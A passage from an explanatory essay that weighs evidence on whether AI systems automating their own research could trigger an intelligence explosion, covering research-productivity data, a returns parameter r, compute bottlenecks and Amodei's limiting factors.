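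Machines could also gather knowledge that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chip factories so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a millimetre high. According to Smith, no one at Zeiss could explain how the company does this, because the skill consists of many small tricks spread among its employees. An AI system with access to cameras and sensors across a factory might collect such tricks and test improvements much faster than people do. Smith does not cite a factory where this has happened, and some experiments would still have to wait for the glass to cool.

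Smith's most ambitious suggestion is that parts of nature follow "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for a person to grasp or explain but simple enough for a machine to use. Linguists spent decades looking for compact rules of conversation without much success, and then language models learned to converse from examples. Smith thinks economies or turbulent fluids might be similar. He argues that Chollet is wrong to expect groups of people with ordinary computers to keep up with such machines, because people can pass on to each other only what they can explain.

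The last argument is hard to reconcile with the first half of his essay. If machines can find patterns that no group of people can, then some of the error that now looks irreducible can be reduced, and people are further from the limit than Chollet supposes. Smith attributes the machines' advantage to memory and data instead of intelligence. But learning to predict the world from evidence is a large part of what intelligence means, so a mind that does this far better because it can hold more in memory is more intelligent in the sense that matters for what it can achieve.

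Weather forecasting gives cloud laws some support. *Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Price et al., 2025) describes GenCast, a DeepMind model that learned from four decades of weather data and makes forecasts without solving the equations of the atmosphere. It was more accurate than the leading conventional system on 97 per cent of 1,320 measures. Meteorologists had been improving their equations for half a century, yet a program could still make better forecasts by learning from the data. GenCast forecasts up to 15 days ahead, which is about as far as chaos allows.

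## Whether research gains become harder to find

Researchers use intelligence to make discoveries, and some of those discoveries make intelligence easier to produce, so research is the closest thing on record to cognitive reinvestment. The record looks discouraging, because in nearly every field economists have measured, progress takes far more researchers than it used to.

### Falling research productivity

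*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) studied research productivity, the rate of improvement divided by the effective number of researchers. For example, if 1,000 researchers raise wheat yields by 2 per cent a year, and a generation later the same growth takes 4,000, research productivity has fallen by three quarters. Bloom and colleagues calculated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average pay of highly educated workers. This allows for the possibility that a growing field hires less talented people, who should earn less and so add less to the count.

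Bloom and colleagues' best-known example is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, a pattern called Moore's law. By 2014, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In a 2017 draft, they had put the figure at more than 75 times. Both versions use the same rate of doubling, so the difference must come from how they counted research. The number of researchers needed clearly rose, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

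| What researchers improved | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip | 18-fold since the early 1970s (about 7% a year) |
| Crop yields, through better seeds | about 5% a year |
| Death rates from cancer | about 5% a year |
| Productivity of the whole US economy | more than 40-fold since the 1930s (about 5% a year) |

The last row shows that American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity grows no faster than it did then. This answers the objection that new industries might make up for exhausted ones, as electricity followed steam. According to Relihan, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

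These results concern proportional gains. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, Clancy found wide agreement that constant research effort does not produce constant proportional growth. It might still produce constant absolute gains. If a fixed group of breeders adds two bushels an acre every year, yields grow by 4 per cent a year when they stand at 50 bushels and by 1.3 per cent when they reach 150. Research productivity, measured by proportional growth, has then fallen by two thirds, although each breeder adds as much grain as before.

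Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* argues instead that markets have become worse at turning breakthroughs into productivity. This could explain part of the economy-wide decline in research productivity. It explains the decline in chips less well, because the chip figures count transistors, a direct measure of the technology. All these figures show what happens when more people do research, so they are much weaker evidence of what would happen if researchers became more able.

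### Thorstad's fishing pond

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses this evidence to argue against Good's intelligence explosion. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. Anglers first catch the fish that bite readily near the surface, and the deeper, warier ones that remain take longer to catch. AI researchers may read and remember far more than people, but they too will make the easy discoveries first and be left with the harder ones. Even a small decline in research productivity would compound into a very large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

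Thorstad adds an example of a steeper decline than any in the table. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from more than 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Regulators also began to demand much more evidence in that period, so the science getting harder is only part of the reason.

He also argues that a single slow step can hold up everything else, just as researchers who thought 1,000 times faster would still have to wait for computers. Mines, chip factories and power stations take time to build, and a delay in any of them could slow AI's improvement.

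Thorstad's most important point is that an explosion requires fast growth to continue through many rounds. Chalmers's example of Turing comes from the beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries, so it cannot show that large gains would continue. Thorstad cites a 1960 model of world population, which was then growing at an accelerating rate. The model gave an infinite population in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that the population would level off at around 11 billion.

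### When growth outruns difficulty

Rising difficulty does not stop progress if research effort rises fast enough. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* makes this point about economies. For example, chip companies sustained Moore's law by adding researchers, whom they had to pay for out of growing sales. An AI developer might get extra researchers from the research itself, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.

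Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. If Q is all the research done so far, efficiency A is proportional to Q^r. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that the research they do each year is proportional to A. Then

dQ/dt ∝ Q^r,

and the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to Q^(r−1). This rises over time if r is greater than 1 and falls if r is less than 1. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. (In Yudkowsky's uranium pile, by contrast, k = 1 only keeps the output steady.)

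If r = 2 and the research done so far is 100 units, doubling efficiency requires a total of 141 units, doubling it again requires 200, and a third doubling requires 283. The three doublings take 41, 59 and 83 more units, so ideas get harder to find. But the number of AI researchers doubles each time while the research needed rises by only 41 per cent, so each doubling takes 71 per cent as long as the one before.

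If r = 0.5, the totals become 400, 1,600 and 6,400 units, and the three doublings require 300, 1,200 and 4,800. The work quadruples each time while the number of researchers only doubles, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take a year.

| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Time for all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.8 years |
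| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years | 16 years | 31 years |

Research productivity falls in all three rows, so we cannot tell from its decline which row describes AI. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while yearly research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. Under steady growth, cumulative effort doubles as often as yearly effort, so r for chips was about 5. For the US economy, r was below one half, because productivity grew by less than 2 per cent a year while research effort grew by more than 4 per cent. Yet research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity for chips may have fallen so fast because research effort was rising so sharply.

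This weakens the use of Moore's law against an intelligence explosion. In Yudkowsky's exchange with Kurzweil, engineers running on their own chips would reach infinite speed after 36 months, assuming each doubling takes the same amount of thought. If r is 5, accounting for the historical rise in difficulty extends this only to about 42 months. The calculation still assumes that nothing except thinking time slows the engineers down. Thorstad's objections about slow steps and about whether growth can last are therefore stronger than his fishing-pond objection that ideas become harder to find. A value of r above 1 could also fall below 1 as software approached the best possible efficiency.

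### Estimates of r for AI software

Economists usually write the rate at which efficiency improves as a constant times A^φ × R^λ, where A is the level of efficiency and R is research effort. If λ is below 1, researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects new progress. In this notation, r = λ/(1 − φ). If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily for some time, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

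Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho used this approach in 2024 on several kinds of software. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) summarises these results as suggesting that r could be above 1, but says the evidence is imperfect and differs between fields. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, concludes more firmly that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI does all of the research. A follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, says that both reports draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, so the Forethought report is not independent support.

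Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected newer data on language models. Staff at leading developers has grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so they assume that research effort triples each year. If efficiency also triples each year, as one of their estimates suggests, r equals 1, exactly on the boundary. Their other efficiency estimates would give quite different values of r.

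| Yearly growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training on text, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training on text, largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Initial training on text, earlier estimate | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development, 2026 estimate | 2.1 |

We therefore cannot tell from the data whether r is above or below 1. All of these estimates also include, as gains from research, any progress that extra computing does not explain. Some of that progress came from better training data, which researchers cannot keep improving indefinitely just by filtering out bad text.

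The gap between the first two rows suggests that new algorithms may help mainly on large computers. If so, developers who stopped buying chips would gain less and less from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which software improvements add nothing once they outpace the available computing power. But developers may have found algorithms suited to large computers only because they were buying large computers. In that case, a shortage of chips would lead them to look for different algorithms.

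### Whether experiments block the loop

The calculation with r assumed that AI researchers could make progress by thinking alone. In practice they test ideas by training models, which takes computing power, and adding researchers does not add computing power. Whitfill and Wu analyze this problem using the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing. If it is below 1, extra thinking without more computing eventually adds almost nothing.

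For example, suppose labour L and computing K matter equally and σ is one half. Research effort is then 2KL/(K + L). One unit of each gives an effort of 1. Increasing labour to a million units with the same computing raises effort to just under 2, and adding more labour can never bring it to 2. An explosion would then require φ to be greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu point out that if φ were greater than 1, progress would accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers, which they find implausible.

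Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries in that decade, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. On these data σ is 2.58, which would allow an explosion. But the largest models also grew, so an experiment at nearly full size became more expensive even though each calculation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted these large experiments instead of raw computing, σ was −0.10. σ can't be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they can run more experiments.

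The data are too weak to show which of these answers is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for the computing used for research, so they assumed that it was always a third of what each company used for training. This implies that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed, yet the second estimate depends on that number. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent. The results would be the same with any constant ratio, but they could differ if the ratio changed over the decade.

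Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so progress could keep accelerating on the same chips. This argument works if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed ability, but not if they have to test each idea at the scale of the newest model. Developers use the same algorithms to make that model more capable, so each test still takes the same share of their chips.

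More intelligent researchers might escape the limit by learning more from small experiments. If results from a model a thousandth of the size carry over to the full one, a developer can run a thousand times as many tests. But AI researchers would have to keep getting better at such extrapolation to prevent a slowdown permanently. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams random amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. The experiment would be expensive, but AI could replace some of the human researchers.

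### How much AI adds to AI research now

AI does not yet do all of the research, so present progress also depends on how much research effort rises as models improve. Cunningham and colleagues measure this against Epoch AI's index of capability. Their condition for an acceleration that needs no further growth in staff or computing is

r × e × 6.5 > 1,

where e is the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point on the index. The 6.5 comes from Epoch's data on how scores rise with computing, and it implies that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r equal to 1, e must be at least 0.15. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to increase the company's research effort by 15 per cent.

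The best available figure is 9 per cent a point, well short of 15. It comes from a fourfold gain in productivity over 16 points. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for programmers, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9 per cent is very likely an overestimate. They conclude that progress is not yet accelerating on its own, but that the feedback is getting stronger.

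Their conclusion is sensitive to both numbers. If efficiency is growing tenfold a year, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, which a real fourfold gain would exceed. But technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain comes to about 4 per cent a point, below either threshold. The average over 16 points may also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the recent rate would be 19 per cent a point.

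Other measures have risen quickly too, but they are hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the amount of code is a poor measure of its usefulness. In a comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than Anthropic's human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI programmers had grown a hundredfold in six months. This shows how much the company values their work, but it measures an input to research rather than its output. If research effort is now growing much faster and efficiency is not, r is lower than the older data suggest.

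Self-reports deserve particular caution. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had sped them up, but they had worked more slowly with the tools. In direct tests, recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to make a program run better, but often fail at complicated debugging.

This uneven ability could produce a burst of progress that soon stops. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if it makes that stage free, the total cost falls by only half. Some programs are also close to their performance limit. One that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think rapid progress is more likely in fields where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and software, than in work where success is harder to judge.

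*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) separates two kinds of improvement that r combines. One lets the same chips run more AI researchers, and the other lets AI do tasks that previously only people could do. The model assumes that the tasks in a research project depend on one another, so adding AI researchers helps less and less while people must still do some of the work. Continued acceleration therefore depends on how fast the human share shrinks. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it cannot show that automating every research task would be enough to sustain the acceleration.

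Forecasts that AI research will be automated differ from forecasts that progress will accelerate. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. If r were 0.5, such a system could still build its successor, but each doubling of efficiency would take twice as long as the one before. In August 2025 METR had asked a narrower question, whether the combined growth of computing and software efficiency would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent.

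### Amodei's limiting factors

Experiments limit other sciences even more than they limit AI research. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discussed such limits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. An air force with no spare planes gains nothing by hiring another pilot, and Amodei argued that people should similarly ask how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

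He imagined millions of AI systems, each more capable than a Nobel prize-winner and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. They would still have to wait for cells to grow and for patients to respond to treatment. Particle physicists already have many clever theories, but even with more intelligence they could not find out which is right without a larger accelerator. Chaotic systems would remain almost as hard to predict as they are now. Laws, habits and governments would delay many changes, as they have delayed nuclear power. The laws of physics would also limit what the systems could do.

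Amodei expects most of these limits to weaken over time, because intelligent systems can work on overcoming them. They might design the accelerator, replace an animal experiment with one on cells, or find a way to run clinical trials faster. He still thinks self-improving AI will change the world less than many people imagine. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes the objection that he has no good reason to be confident that much more intelligent systems could not get around these obstacles faster. In a January 2026 essay that Lockwood quotes, he wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor on its own, which would produce more intelligence sooner without making cells grow faster.

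He believes the returns are high in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as gene editing, accounts for more than half of all progress. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. His evidence is that the same few people often make several of them, that they often need little money, and that many of the discoveries could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

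This evidence is suggestive, but it has other possible explanations. A scientist who has made one great discovery attracts better students and gets more freedom, which help her make another. CRISPR may have been delayed because too few people were looking at it, in which case many AI systems of ordinary ability would have helped as much as one brilliant one. We also hear about the cheap projects that succeeded but not the many that failed.

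The limits can also delay progress without lowering its eventual rate. Suppose biologists discover treatments ten times as fast, but each treatment still needs eight years of trials. Patients would see no difference for eight years. After that, ten times as many treatments would arrive every year, provided there were enough clinics and volunteers to test them all at once. Experiments that must follow one another are a more serious obstacle. If a cure requires ten experiments in sequence, each lasting a year, it takes at least ten years however quickly the researchers think. More intelligent researchers could finish sooner only by choosing better experiments, so that they needed fewer.
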